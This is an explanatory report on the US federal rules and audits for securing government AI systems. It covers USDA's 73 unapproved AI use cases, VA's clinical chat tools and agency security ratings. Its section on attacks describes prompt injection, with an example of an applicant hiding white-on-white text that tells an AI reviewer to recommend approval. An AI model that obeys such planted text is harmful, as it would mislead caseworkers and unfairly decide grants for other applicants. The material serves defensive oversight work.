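# How Well Governments Secure Their Own AI Systems Against Attack: The US Federal Record

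## How federal agencies must protect their systems, and who checks

The US government uses artificial intelligence (AI) to translate documents, screen job applicants and spot benefit fraud, among other things. These tools run on government or rented servers, log in to accounts and read official records, so an outsider might try to break into them or trick them. The record of how well agencies guard against this is partly public. Congress requires agencies to secure their computer systems and requires independent auditors to examine the results every year.

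Most of the security rules for government AI are the rules for government computers, so a chatbot falls under the same law as a payroll database. In April 2025 the White House set new AI-specific requirements, but these deal mainly with bad automated decisions and leave most security to the older rules.

### Who writes the rules

Congress set out the basic duties in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, or FISMA. The head of each agency is responsible for protecting its information and systems in proportion to the harm that unauthorized access, disclosure, disruption or destruction would cause. The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* section, which codifies this part of the act, extends the duty to systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf. An agency therefore remains responsible for securing an AI service it rents from a software company.

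The agency head delegates the daily work to a chief information officer, who appoints a senior security officer. Together they run an agency-wide security program, with periodic risk assessments, security plans, staff training and a process for fixing weaknesses. At least once a year, the agency must test the controls on every system in its inventory. "Controls" is the auditors' word for safeguards of any kind, from password rules to locked server rooms. The agency must notify Congress of a major incident within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that it happened.

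FISMA leaves the details to two bodies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues security policy for agencies, oversees their compliance and reports to Congress every year. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department, develops the technical standards that agencies must meet.

Until January 2026, OMB required agencies to have software producers attest that they followed secure development practices. OMB then ended that mandate, criticizing "unproven and burdensome" processes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Each agency now decides whether the maker of an AI tool it buys must give such an assurance.

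### Who gives the orders

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can respond to a particular danger across the government by issuing a binding operational directive (BOD). CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 23-01* defines a BOD as "a compulsory direction" to executive branch agencies for safeguarding federal information and systems. CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* lists a 2017 directive ordering agencies to remove Kaspersky-branded products, a 2021 directive on software flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and a December 2024 directive on the security of cloud services. The most recent major example is BOD 26-04 of June 2026, in which CISA (2026) told agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and let lower-risk ones wait.

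CISA also issues emergency directives in response to specific known or suspected threats. It issued one in December 2020, after attackers compromised SolarWinds Orion, a network management product.

Agencies must obey both kinds of order. But the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* section makes OMB responsible for holding agencies to account, and OMB can revise or repeal a binding directive that departs from its policies. CISA therefore has less power over a slow agency than the word "binding" suggests.

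These orders affect private companies indirectly. BOD 26-04 does not apply to federal contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP, the program that assesses the security of commercial cloud services for the whole government, gave cloud providers until December 7, 2026 to adopt new rules for finding and handling flaws, in line with CISA's directive (FedRAMP, 2026).

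CISA's directives cover only civilian agencies. They do not apply to national security systems, which include those used for intelligence work, cryptology, military command and weapons, and any that must stay classified. They also do not apply to Defense Department and intelligence systems whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on the mission. Congress specified that a routine payroll or personnel application does not count as a national security system merely because it serves a military mission.

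The U.S. Code's *National security systems* section makes the head of each agency that operates a national security system responsible for protecting it. The agency head also chooses who evaluates the system. OMB's reports to Congress summarize the results in a protected form, and some intelligence evaluations go only to the oversight committees. This matters for AI because national security agencies are under orders to adopt it faster. A June 2026 presidential memo called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to guard advanced models and their data centers against foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Outsiders have little way to judge the agencies' progress, and the public evidence is mostly about civilian agencies.

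### Who checks

Most large agencies have an inspector general (IG), an auditor who works inside the agency but independently of its management. Every year the IG, or an outside auditor the IG picks, evaluates the agency's security program and scores parts of it on a five-level scale. Level 4 generally counts as effective.

An agency must test every system in its inventory each year, but its inspector general need only test "a representative subset," in the words of the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* title. A small AI tool may therefore go years without an inspector general looking at it. Agencies and evaluators must also protect details that could help an attacker, so published audit reports tend to be less detailed than the audits themselves.

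IGs can examine a single subject in more depth. In May 2026 the Department of Agriculture (USDA) Office of Inspector General published such an inspection, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, which also contains useful definitions for the AI rules.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also reviews security across agencies from time to time. For a 2020 report on binding directives, GAO examined the five directives in effect in December 2018 and a random sample of 12 civilian agencies. CISA monitors how agencies carry out security policy, and it may hunt for intruders in a civilian agency's networks without warning the agency first.

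### What OMB requires for AI

The main AI rules are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). OMB issued it on April 3, 2025 to replace a Biden-era memo, and the White House's online list of OMB memoranda showed no successor as of early July 2026. The memo's first purpose is to speed up agencies' use of AI. OMB told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold back AI, while keeping safeguards for uses that could seriously affect people.

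The memo came with a calendar:

| Deadline | Requirement | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| June 2, 2025 (60 days) | Name a chief AI officer | All covered agencies |
| July 2, 2025 (90 days) | Convene an AI governance board that includes cybersecurity staff | Large agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act |
| September 30, 2025 (180 days) | Publish an AI strategy | The same large agencies |
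| September 30, 2025 (180 days) | Publish a compliance plan, then a new one every two years until 2036 | All covered agencies |
| December 29, 2025 (270 days) | Update policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy where necessary; write a policy on generative AI | All covered agencies |
| April 3, 2026 (365 days) | Document the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI | All except the intelligence community |
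| Every year | List all AI use cases and publish a version of the list | All except Defense and the intelligence community |

A "use case" is one purpose for which an agency uses AI, so a single product can account for several. "High-impact" AI is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, health or critical infrastructure. OMB requires seven practices for it:

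- testing before deployment
- a written impact assessment
- ongoing monitoring
- training for the people who operate the tool
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- a way for affected people to get a human review or appeal
- a channel for feedback from users and the public

An agency must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply, with two exceptions. A chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them.

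Security is a fairly small part of OMB's memo. OMB named "adversarial evasion or manipulation of AI" as one source of risk, and it wanted monitoring to catch harm to a tool's security as well as its performance. But it left the security and confidentiality of the data that goes into AI models out of its definition of AI risk, and told agencies to keep following general policy on information systems. In effect, anyone who wants to know whether a government AI tool is secure has to look at the agency's FISMA program. The memo also does not apply to AI in national security systems.

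### One tool, from proposal to operation

Suppose a housing agency wants a tool to help caseworkers with grant applications. The tool will read each applicant's letter and attached documents, look up the applicant's record, write a summary and recommend a decision. A company supplies the AI model through a commercial cloud. The tool reaches the agency's records through a service account, which is a login for software rather than a person.

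The project starts with an entry in the agency's inventory of AI use cases. OMB requires agencies to update the inventory only once a year, though it encourages them to revise the public list throughout the year. A tool adopted just after the annual update could therefore run for months without being listed.

The next step is to determine whether the tool is high-impact. OMB presumes that AI in 15 categories, including ruling on requests for government benefits, is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision. The tool can still be high-impact if a caseworker approves each recommendation. If the housing office thinks the tool is not high-impact, an official must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer.

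Deciding whether a use is high-impact involves judgment, and the decision matters a lot because the seven practices apply only to high-impact uses. Hiring is also on OMB's list. Yet in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) took the view that AI that supports applicant evaluation and pre-offer quality control is likely not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

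The agency then makes two separate risk assessments, and it can do one well while neglecting the other. Under FISMA, it assesses how much harm would follow if someone stole, altered or destroyed the applicants' records, or knocked the system offline. Under M-25-21, it assesses whether the tool suits its purpose, whether the data behind it are good enough, and how it might affect applicants' privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the tool comments on the M-25-21 assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

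Before the system goes live, it needs an authorization to operate (ATO), which NIST's guidance defines as a senior official's formal decision to let an information system run. That official reviews a package of documents on the system and its controls, can require changes, and then accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. If FedRAMP has already assessed the cloud service, the agency can reuse that assessment, which is the program's purpose.

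When a tool has no ATO, no authorized official has formally accepted the risk. According to the USDA Office of Inspector General, management then lacks assurance that the controls are in place. The controls may still be in place, and a missing ATO does not mean that anyone has broken in. An ATO also does not guarantee that anyone assessed the AI in a system, because it covers the whole system, while M-25-21 covers the AI function inside it. If a vendor adds an AI assistant to office software that the agency authorized two years ago, the system has an ATO, but the official who signed it never considered the assistant.

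The agency has to keep monitoring the tool once it is running. CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program supplies agencies with commercial tools that show, in near real time, what is on their networks and where the weaknesses are. All the large agencies except the Defense Department take part. In *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements*, Young (2025), then OMB's director, told agencies to report at least 90 percent of government-furnished equipment through the program.

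Agencies also keep logs, the records of who did what on a system. In May 2026, OMB replaced its logging rules with a more selective approach that focuses on continuous event monitoring and investigating threats, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). If the agency does not log which documents the housing tool read and what it did afterwards, investigators may never learn why it recommended a particular grant.

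### Four ways to attack it

An attacker may be able to compromise an AI tool without attacking the model itself. The housing tool runs on servers and in cloud accounts, behind login pages, and any of these can have an unpatched flaw, a weak password or an insecure setting. Someone who gets in that way could read the applications, copy the tool's instructions or change its output. These attacks predate AI tools and work the same way on websites and databases.

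Attackers can also use the material the tool reads. Programmers can keep commands separate from data in ordinary software, so a database can store a letter without treating its text as commands. A language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, has no firm boundary between the two. The agency's instructions, the caseworker's question and the applicant's letter all reach the model as text, and it relies on patterns from its training to determine which parts to follow. An applicant could add a line to the letter, in white type on a white background, telling any AI reviewer to describe the application as complete and recommend approval. The caseworker would see nothing unusual, but the model might follow the instruction.

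This technique is known as prompt injection. An attacker only has to get text in front of the tool, which takes no password or software flaw, and public agencies routinely invite people to send them text. Developers can train models to resist planted instructions, filter suspicious input and have a person approve important actions. Each measure makes the attack less likely to succeed, but none rules it out.

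The damage an attack does depends largely on the tool's permissions. If the housing tool can only write summaries, a planted instruction produces a misleading summary. If it can send email and open any applicant's file, it might send one person's records to another. The problem is more serious with AI agents, which act through other software, often in many steps and with little supervision. Permissions can also be abused in other ways. An attacker who steals the service account's credentials can do everything the tool can do, without involving the model, and a dishonest employee might ask the tool for files she is not allowed to open. The standard remedy is to give each account only the access its job requires. This takes discipline, because broad access is easier to set up and makes a tool more useful.

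Finally, staff may use AI tools without the IT department's approval or oversight, which the USDA inspector general calls "shadow AI." A caseworker with a backlog might paste applicants' letters into a free web chatbot, which could send sensitive data outside the agency without any attacker being involved. A shadow tool has gone through none of the steps that the housing tool did, and if something goes wrong, security staff may have no logs and may not even know the tool exists.

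### What ordinary audits can reveal about AI

IGs and GAO were checking patches, cloud settings, account permissions and inventories long before agencies had chatbots. The results are also evidence about AI security because AI tools depend on the same things. If an agency is slow to patch its servers, the AI tools on those servers are exposed too, however well the models behave. An agency that cannot produce a reliable list of its devices and software is unlikely to have a reliable list of its AI tools. One that leaves old accounts with excessive access will probably struggle to keep an AI agent's access narrow.

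A bad audit is much stronger evidence about an AI system's security than a good one. Serious weaknesses in a network put everything on it at risk, but a model on a sound network may still follow a hidden instruction. An auditor can confirm that the housing tool has an ATO, a narrowly limited service account and proper logs without ever testing it on a letter that contains such an instruction. Those findings would still be useful, because narrow permissions and good logs limit the damage when the model is fooled, but they don't show how often it would be fooled.

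Somebody has to attack an AI tool on purpose to learn whether it can be tricked. M-25-21 requires agencies to test a high-impact tool before using it, and an agency without access to the model's code or data can do so by sending it queries and observing the answers. But OMB describes this testing in terms of expected real-world outcomes and benefits, and none of the memo's seven practices requires an agency to try to trick its own tool. An agency can still choose to do so, or the official who signs the authorization to operate (ATO) can insist on it. If an outside company owns the model, the results may soon be out of date, because the company can update the model after the test.

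## AI in use without security approval: Agriculture, Veterans Affairs and Energy

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses AI to spot supply chain risks, estimate corn and soybean yields and make recommendations during permitting, according to Government Executive's *USDA is using AI, but doesn’t have the required controls*. In May 2026 the department's inspector general reported that most of the AI uses on the department's own list had no authorization to operate (ATO), the approval given through the ordinary security process.

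The inspectors general for Veterans Affairs (VA) and Energy have also criticized how their departments manage AI. The VA review dealt with patient safety and the Energy report with department-wide governance. Only the Agriculture auditors counted missing security approvals.

### What inspectors found at Agriculture

The USDA Office of Inspector General did its fieldwork remotely from July 2025 to March 2026. Inspectors interviewed staff of the Office of the Chief Information Officer, which runs the department's IT, read its policies and examined all 82 operational AI use cases from the 2024 inventory. They used the 2024 inventory because the next one did not come out until January 2026. FedScoop reported that the administration had postponed the inventory deadline, citing the 43-day government shutdown.

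The inventory covers very different kinds of software. Under OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), no system was too simple to count as AI, and AI built into another application counted too. The guidance excluded most research projects and any software that only follows instructions people have written. A small statistical model that helps forecast a harvest can therefore have its own entry, just as a chatbot does.

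A 2014 USDA regulation requires every IT system, including cloud services and contractor-provided systems, to have an ATO before it operates. Staff must keep the supporting documents in a central database called Cyber Security Assessment and Management (CSAM). The inspectors found that 73 of the 82 use cases (89 percent) had no ATO before operation and did not appear in CSAM. The other nine had an ATO, but two of them lacked required documents in the database.

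The department did better on some of the newer AI requirements. The inspectors checked seven from M-25-21, OMB's April 2025 memo on AI:

| Requirement | Deadline | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a chief AI officer | June 2, 2025 | Yes |
| Develop a compliance plan | September 30, 2025 | Yes |
| Develop and publish an AI strategy | September 30, 2025 | Yes |
| Update agency policies | December 29, 2025 | No |
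| Develop a generative AI policy | December 29, 2025 | No |
| Publish an inventory of AI use cases | Every year | Yes |
| Apply the minimum safeguards to high-impact AI | April 3, 2026 | No |

USDA had named an official and published its plans and lists, but it had missed the requirements that would change how staff build and use AI. The inspectors were fairly generous with their "yes" marks. They gave credit for a compliance plan dated October 2025, the month after the deadline, and for an inventory whose accuracy they could not verify. The final "no" is for a deadline that fell after fieldwork ended, and USDA was less than six weeks late at publication.

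The "no" on generative AI needs some qualification too. USDA (2023) had issued interim guidance that October, which covered all employees and contractors and sent requests to a review board, although Government Executive reported that the department had no generative AI policy. According to slides that the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) posted online, USDA staff may not put personal or nonpublic information into a public AI tool, and the board gives extra scrutiny to any use that would move data to a system without a USDA ATO.

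But OMB wanted an up-to-date policy, and USDA did not finish one in time. In *USDA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, Christopher Alvares (2025), the department's chief data and AI officer, expected a department-wide AI regulation, with an appendix on generative AI, to come out that fall. The slides gave December 2025 as the expected date. When the inspectors asked for AI policies and procedures, officials said they had not updated or developed any.

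### Eight use cases that might be high-impact

The inspectors also looked at how USDA decides which uses are high-impact, since only those need OMB's seven extra practices. They picked eight use cases whose descriptions seemed to fit OMB's definition and asked for records of how officials had classified each one. The IT office had not performed or documented the reviews.

The inspectors found that USDA had no proper record of considering whether its AI uses were high-impact, even for those most likely to need extra safeguards. They did not conclude that any of the eight cases was high-impact. Because the eight were hand-picked, they cannot support an estimate for all 82, and the inspectors did not offer one.

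Alvares gave a more favorable account, writing that the chief AI officer reviews every use case in the inventory and works with its owner to decide whether it is high-impact. Both accounts could be true if the reviews were informal. He also acknowledged that, until the department hired an outside testing contractor, he relied on "evidence and testimonials" from the people leading the AI products to judge whether the products met the minimum practices.

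OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* lists 89 use cases for USDA, a total that can include planned and retired projects. USDA labeled only four of them as affecting people's rights or safety, two labels that OMB later merged into "high-impact." VA labeled 145 of its 229. A large gap is to be expected because VA runs hospitals, but without records nobody outside USDA can tell whether four was the right number.

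### Self-reporting and shadow AI

USDA builds its AI inventory from what staff report. According to the inspectors, the department asks the owners of AI use cases to report them once a year, most recently on September 2, 2025. Alvares described the request as semi-annual and wrote that data officers in each part of the department follow up on the answers. The inspectors concluded that they could not verify that the inventory was complete and accurate.

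Other agencies had this problem earlier. When GAO examined 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022, it found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Some entries lacked required details, and two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. These were mistakes in existing entries, and an auditor has a much harder time finding a tool that nobody entered.

The inspectors linked the inventory to shadow AI because it relies on self-reporting. They warned that self-reporting can create "a false sense of security" and leave systems on the network that USDA does not know about and that could leak data. An employee who uses an unapproved chatbot has little incentive to mention it on an official form. The inspectors did not count any shadow tools or describe a case, so their report is evidence that conditions allow shadow AI, but it does not show how much exists.

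The department has some ways to detect or block unapproved AI without relying on staff to report it. Alvares wrote that it had set up automatic rules in its cloud services to enforce its interim procedures on generative AI. He thought the department could extend the rules to other kinds of AI and to cloud services bought through other contracts. The rules can stop a team from turning on an unapproved model in the department's cloud, but they would not necessarily catch someone pasting a farmer's records into a chatbot in a web browser.

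### Why the controls came later

The inspectors blamed USDA's process for adopting AI, which put implementation ahead of cybersecurity and governance. They added that security and privacy problems are harder and more expensive to fix once a tool is in use.

In his plan, Alvares also described a shortage of money and staff. He said an "austere budget environment" raised the risk of improper deployments. For commercial software containing generative AI, the problems he listed were too few resources to review terms of service, inadequate assessment of guardrails, insufficient testing, and difficulty finding out which underlying model a product used. He noted that vendors were quickly adding generative AI to their products, which made these problems worse.

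These explanations could both be true, but they call for different remedies. If the department did things in the wrong order, it can add an approval step before launch. If it lacks people to do the reviews, a new step will produce either a backlog or approvals that mean little. A staff shortage still seems possible. In October 2026, a USDA IT official said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop on AI "untenable," as Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

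### How much the figure of 73 proves

The inspectors reported no breach of any of the 73 use cases and wrote only that USDA's AI "could be vulnerable." They were checking compliance with regulations and did not report attacking any of the tools.

Some of the 73 may also have run inside systems that USDA had already approved. The department counts use cases, but an ATO covers a system, which can host several use cases. A crop forecasting model, for example, might run on a data platform that has had an ATO for years. Because OMB's reporting form asked whether each use case had an associated ATO "for an AI system," the model's owner could have answered no in good faith.

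USDA did not know how often this happened. Alvares wrote in October 2025 that the department would work during fiscal year 2026 to identify authorized systems that contain AI. In March 2026, officials told the inspectors that they were still exploring a way to flag such systems in CSAM and had no final date for doing so. If the database did not show which approved systems contained AI, a search for a particular AI tool could easily have returned nothing.

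Some evidence suggests that approved systems did not already cover many of the 73 use cases. The inspectors titled their breakdown of the 82 use cases "System ATO Status for Active AI Use Cases," which suggests that they were looking for approvals of the surrounding systems and not only for AI-specific ones. The IT office also agreed with the finding and did not object in its written response that approved systems already covered many of the 73, though it had every reason to do so if they did. However, the inspectors did not explain in their findings how they matched use cases to systems, so it remains unclear how many of the 73 were covered.

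Probably at most 73 of the listed use cases ran outside any approved system. A model on an approved platform benefits from that platform's login controls, patching and monitoring, while a standalone tool with no ATO may have none of these. But even if all 73 were on approved platforms, the department could not show it.

The count also gives every use case equal weight. A yield model that reads public weather data would count as much as a tool that handles loan applications, though a compromise of the loan tool would do far more harm. Ranking the 73 by danger would require knowing what data each can access and what it can do, which is the sort of information an ATO package contains.

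USDA has also done some testing that an ATO may not involve. According to Alvares, volunteers from across the department red-team AI products before release by trying to get around their guardrails. He wrote that they had found "numerous major and minor issues" that traditional IT governance and testing had overlooked, and that development teams need clean results from these exercises. Such tests help show whether an attacker could trick the tools, but this is the department's own account. It gives no figures for the products tested or the issues found, and the inspectors did not assess it.

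### What Agriculture promised

The inspectors made four recommendations, and the IT office agreed to all of them:

| Recommendation | USDA's plan | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI inventory continually up to date | An AI checklist for all IT purchases, which the chief AI officer or a delegate approves or denies | June 30, 2026 |
| Make sure staff assess which uses are high-impact | A department-wide regulation requiring a standard impact assessment for every AI use case | September 30, 2026 |
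| Update policies to cover AI | A review of IT policies, with revisions or interim guidance where needed | December 31, 2026 |
| Require a risk assessment, an ATO decision and an impact analysis before AI goes on the network | A process for reviewing approved systems, and new ones that need an ATO, when they introduce AI | December 31, 2026 |

The plans have gaps. A purchasing checklist will catch AI products the department buys, but not free websites, models that staff build, or assistants that vendors add to software the department already owns. The planned review of approved systems could catch those assistants. More surprisingly, USDA did not explicitly commit to either authorizing the 73 existing use cases or switching them off. The impact assessments should eventually cover all 73, but they examine effects on people and do not replace a security review.

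The first two deadlines have passed, and there is little public sign of whether USDA met them. In August 2026 its public page, USDA's *Artificial Intelligence Inventory*, still offered the files from January, but the department could be keeping a better internal list and publishing it once a year. The IT office has a year from the inspectors' acceptance of its plans to finish the work, and it must send proof of completion to the department's chief financial officer, so the public may hear nothing even if the work is on schedule.

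Sam Berry left his post as the department's chief information officer in September to focus on modernizing farmers' records, as Will (2026) reported in *USDA CIO Sam Berry departs role to focus on farmer record modernization*. The regulation on impact assessments was due about two weeks later. Berry's deputy, Kimberly Jackson, had signed the response to the inspectors, so his departure did not necessarily disrupt the work.

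### Chat tools in VA hospitals

The VA inspector general's office began a review of AI chat tools in October 2025, finished its analysis in February 2026 and published the results in June as *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). It covered two general-purpose tools that the Veterans Health Administration, which runs VA's hospitals and clinics, lets staff use with patient information. They are VA GPT, which VA built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician can paste in visit notes with an instruction and get back a draft for the medical record or a summary of the patient's care.

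VA has no way to measure how much clinical work staff do with these tools, and the inspectors could find only indirect indicators. VA's online discussion site for VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days, but that figure doesn't show how many clinicians used the tool to treat patients. VA staff had also built an app for sharing prompts, or instructions for the AI. The inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical, mostly for writing notes.

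VA had not classified either chat tool as high-impact, so neither had to meet OMB's seven practices. Yet it did classify Ambient AI Scribe, a pilot tool that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note, as high-impact. The inspectors pointed out that most of the shared clinical prompts did a similar job. VA's AI leaders had compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text.

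They were concerned about errors in medical records. They cited an outside study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5 percent of statements were hallucinations, meaning false or fabricated. The researchers judged that 44 percent of these hallucinations might affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The AI also left out 3.5 percent of the clinically relevant sentences. The study tested a different tool in a study setting, so its results indicate what can go wrong but don't measure how often VA GPT errs.

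The inspectors then searched VA's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. This offers little reassurance, because the system had no category for AI and VA could not identify which records an AI had helped to write. If a chatbot omitted an allergy from a summary and the patient had a reaction, staff might well report the reaction without knowing that AI was involved.

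VA leaders said they had put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One of them told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." The inspectors agreed that this matched OMB's instruction to clear away unnecessary bureaucracy. But the same OMB memo tells agencies to manage AI in proportion to its risks, and the inspectors thought VA had neglected that instruction. Inspectors found that officials at both VA and Agriculture had put adoption ahead of safeguards. At VA, there is direct testimony that the White House's push for speed influenced the decision.

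These findings are not about security. The team, from the office's healthcare inspections branch, read documents and interviewed leaders. It did not examine whether the chat tools had ATOs, whether an outsider could access patient data, or whether planted text could mislead the models. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reported that VA's approach may have introduced "more vulnerabilities," which readers might take to mean openings for hackers. VA had approved both tools for use with patient information, so they were not shadow AI.

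Some details in the review bear on security, though the inspectors did not treat them as security issues. Local staff of the Veterans Health Administration can develop or acquire their own AI without formal approval from the central AI teams, though they may consult them. That could leave the central teams with the same blind spot that the inspectors criticized at Agriculture. VA also cannot trace AI-written text, which would hamper an investigation if someone tampered with a tool.

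Neither tool could search the web during the review, but the Veterans Health Administration has since reported that web search is on in Copilot Chat. This gives attackers a possible route for prompt injection. The risk depends on how Microsoft and VA have set up the feature, which the review does not cover.

VA responded faster to this review than Agriculture did to its own. Inspectors had issued an early warning in January, according to VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By the time of the full report, VA's AI leaders had given patient-safety staff a seat on the committee that assesses AI, and those staff were arranging to add an AI category to the reporting system. VA also agreed to three recommendations, one of them only "in principle": define permissible clinical uses, consider giving the chat tools the safeguards that Ambient AI Scribe has, and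 include AI in patient-safety monitoring. It set a target of April 2027 for all three. These steps would not resolve the security questions, even if VA completed them all.

### Energy's missing framework

There is less evidence on the Energy Department. Its inspector general must list the department's most serious management challenges every year, and the fiscal year 2026 list included artificial intelligence. In DOE OIG's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025), the inspector general wrote that the department "should establish a comprehensive governance framework" for developing and deploying new technologies. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the department lacks an enterprise-wide framework, which is a fair inference but slightly stronger than the original wording.

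The inspector general based the list on past and ongoing work and on a judgment about priorities. The list is not an audit of AI systems, and it does not count tools, approvals or missing safeguards. According to the list, the department was developing an AI strategy and compliance plan that would cover security and governance, both due by September 30, 2025. Although the list came out on December 17, some of its progress notes describe events in October 2025 as still to come, so it does not show that the department missed the deadline.

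The Department of Energy uses AI to model energy systems, automate permits, improve the stability of the electric grid and secure critical infrastructure, and it has identified 16 sites on its land as possible locations for AI data centers. Much of its AI work takes place at national laboratories and other contractor-run sites, all of which a common AI framework would have to cover. These laboratories and sites have considerable freedom to tailor their own security, which the inspector general sees as a weakness in the department's cybersecurity overall.

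The department also has fewer people for the job, having lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, mostly through resignation programs and retirements. In advice on AI itself, the inspector general focused on data, saying the department needs a catalog of what it has, shared terms for describing it and consistent standards. Without these, AI projects will struggle to give accurate results.

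### How far the Agriculture result generalizes

No comparable count of ATOs for another department's AI seems to be public, so there is no good way to tell whether 73 out of 82 is typical. Other auditors and researchers have found a looser pattern of incomplete paperwork. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general concluded that the agency needed an AI governance board, a generative AI strategy and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). That month the inspector general for tax administration found that the Internal Revenue Service inconsistently tracked data-quality checks on its high-impact AI, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). These problems make AI harder to oversee, but neither is a missing security approval.

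The number of tools needing review has grown quickly. Agencies listed 3,611 use cases for 2025, which Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) described as a 105 percent increase over the 1,757 reported for 2024. OMB's fuller file for 2024 contains 2,133, which makes the increase 69 percent. Even that growth would strain a security office that already had a backlog, and it also means the list the USDA inspectors worked from is well out of date.

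Classification is also unreliable across the government. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, matched entries across successive inventories by name and description, because the entries have no permanent ID numbers. They examined 272 uses that agencies had labeled as affecting rights or safety in 2024. In the 2025 inventory, 44 of them fell outside the new high-impact category, and for most of those 44 the agency gave no reason or only a template sentence.

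OMB had changed the category in the meantime, but Das and colleagues note that it defined the new one by the same kinds of effects, so the change does not obviously explain why so many uses dropped out. FedScoop reported that several agencies edited their inventories around the April 2026 deadline for high-impact safeguards, and some removed the high-impact label. The timing suggests that some may have been trying to avoid the rules, but some of the original labels may have been too cautious. Without stated reasons, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

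Other departments have issued generative AI policies, which USDA had not done. The Department of the Interior published its *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) in February 2026, some weeks after OMB's deadline. Its publication shows that a large department could get a policy through clearance, but not whether staff follow it.

Published audits that praise a department's AI security are hard to find, partly because inspectors general tend to choose subjects where they expect problems. The shortage is therefore weaker evidence about federal AI security than the Agriculture count. The nearest thing to a favorable finding is the VA inspectors' description of Ambient AI Scribe, which lists steps VA was taking that correspond to OMB's seven practices. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported having established operator training for fewer than one in five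 high-impact uses across the government, so VA appears to have done better than the norm on training for the Scribe. But the inspectors used the Scribe as a benchmark for the chat tools and did not report testing how well its safeguards worked.

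## Annual security ratings of federal agencies

No other department seems to have published a count like Agriculture's, but inspectors general rate every large department's whole security program each year. In fiscal year 2023, the latest year with a government-wide count, they rated only eight large agencies' programs effective.

The ratings do not cover individual AI tools, only the wider security practices that those tools depend on.

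### How an inspector general reaches a rating

OMB writes the questions with the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) has 25 questions, down from 37 the year before. IGs answer 20 of them, the core questions, every year. The other five are new supplemental questions that OMB wrote for fiscal year 2025. Three cover governance, one covers data inventories, and one covers monitoring the security of everything the agency owns.

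The answer to each question is a level from 1 to 5. The last column below only illustrates how the levels might apply to an agency's list of its software.

| Level | What it means | A software list at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | The agency has no formal policy and reacts to problems as they arise | Nobody is responsible for keeping a list |
| 2. Defined | The agency has a written policy but does not apply it consistently | A policy requires a list, but some offices never report |
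| 3. Consistently implemented | Staff follow the policy, but the agency lacks good measures of whether it works | Every office reports, but nobody checks what is missing |
| 4. Managed and measurable | The agency measures results and uses them to make changes | Staff compare the list with network scans and fix the gaps |
| 5. Optimized | The agency updates its practices regularly as threats and technology change | The list updates automatically, and staff adjust it for new kinds of software |

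The questions fall under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The IG averages the core answers within each function, then averages the functions to get a score for the whole program. The IG averages the supplemental answers separately.

Level 4 is OMB's benchmark for an effective program, but an IG can call a program effective at a lower level if that level suits the agency's risks. OMB also tells IGs to consider evidence beyond the average, including penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in), progress on old recommendations and recent security incidents. In OMB's hypothetical example, the IG judges one function effective at 3.6 and another not effective at 3.4. Two IGs could therefore reach different ratings from the same answers.

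IGs explain their judgments in CyberScope, the online system where they submit their answers, but most of that detail stays private. The Federal Reserve's IG, who also oversees the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), left the detailed answers out of the *2025 Audit of the CFPB's Information Security Program* (2025) because they were sensitive, so the public can see the bureau's overall level but not which answers lowered it.

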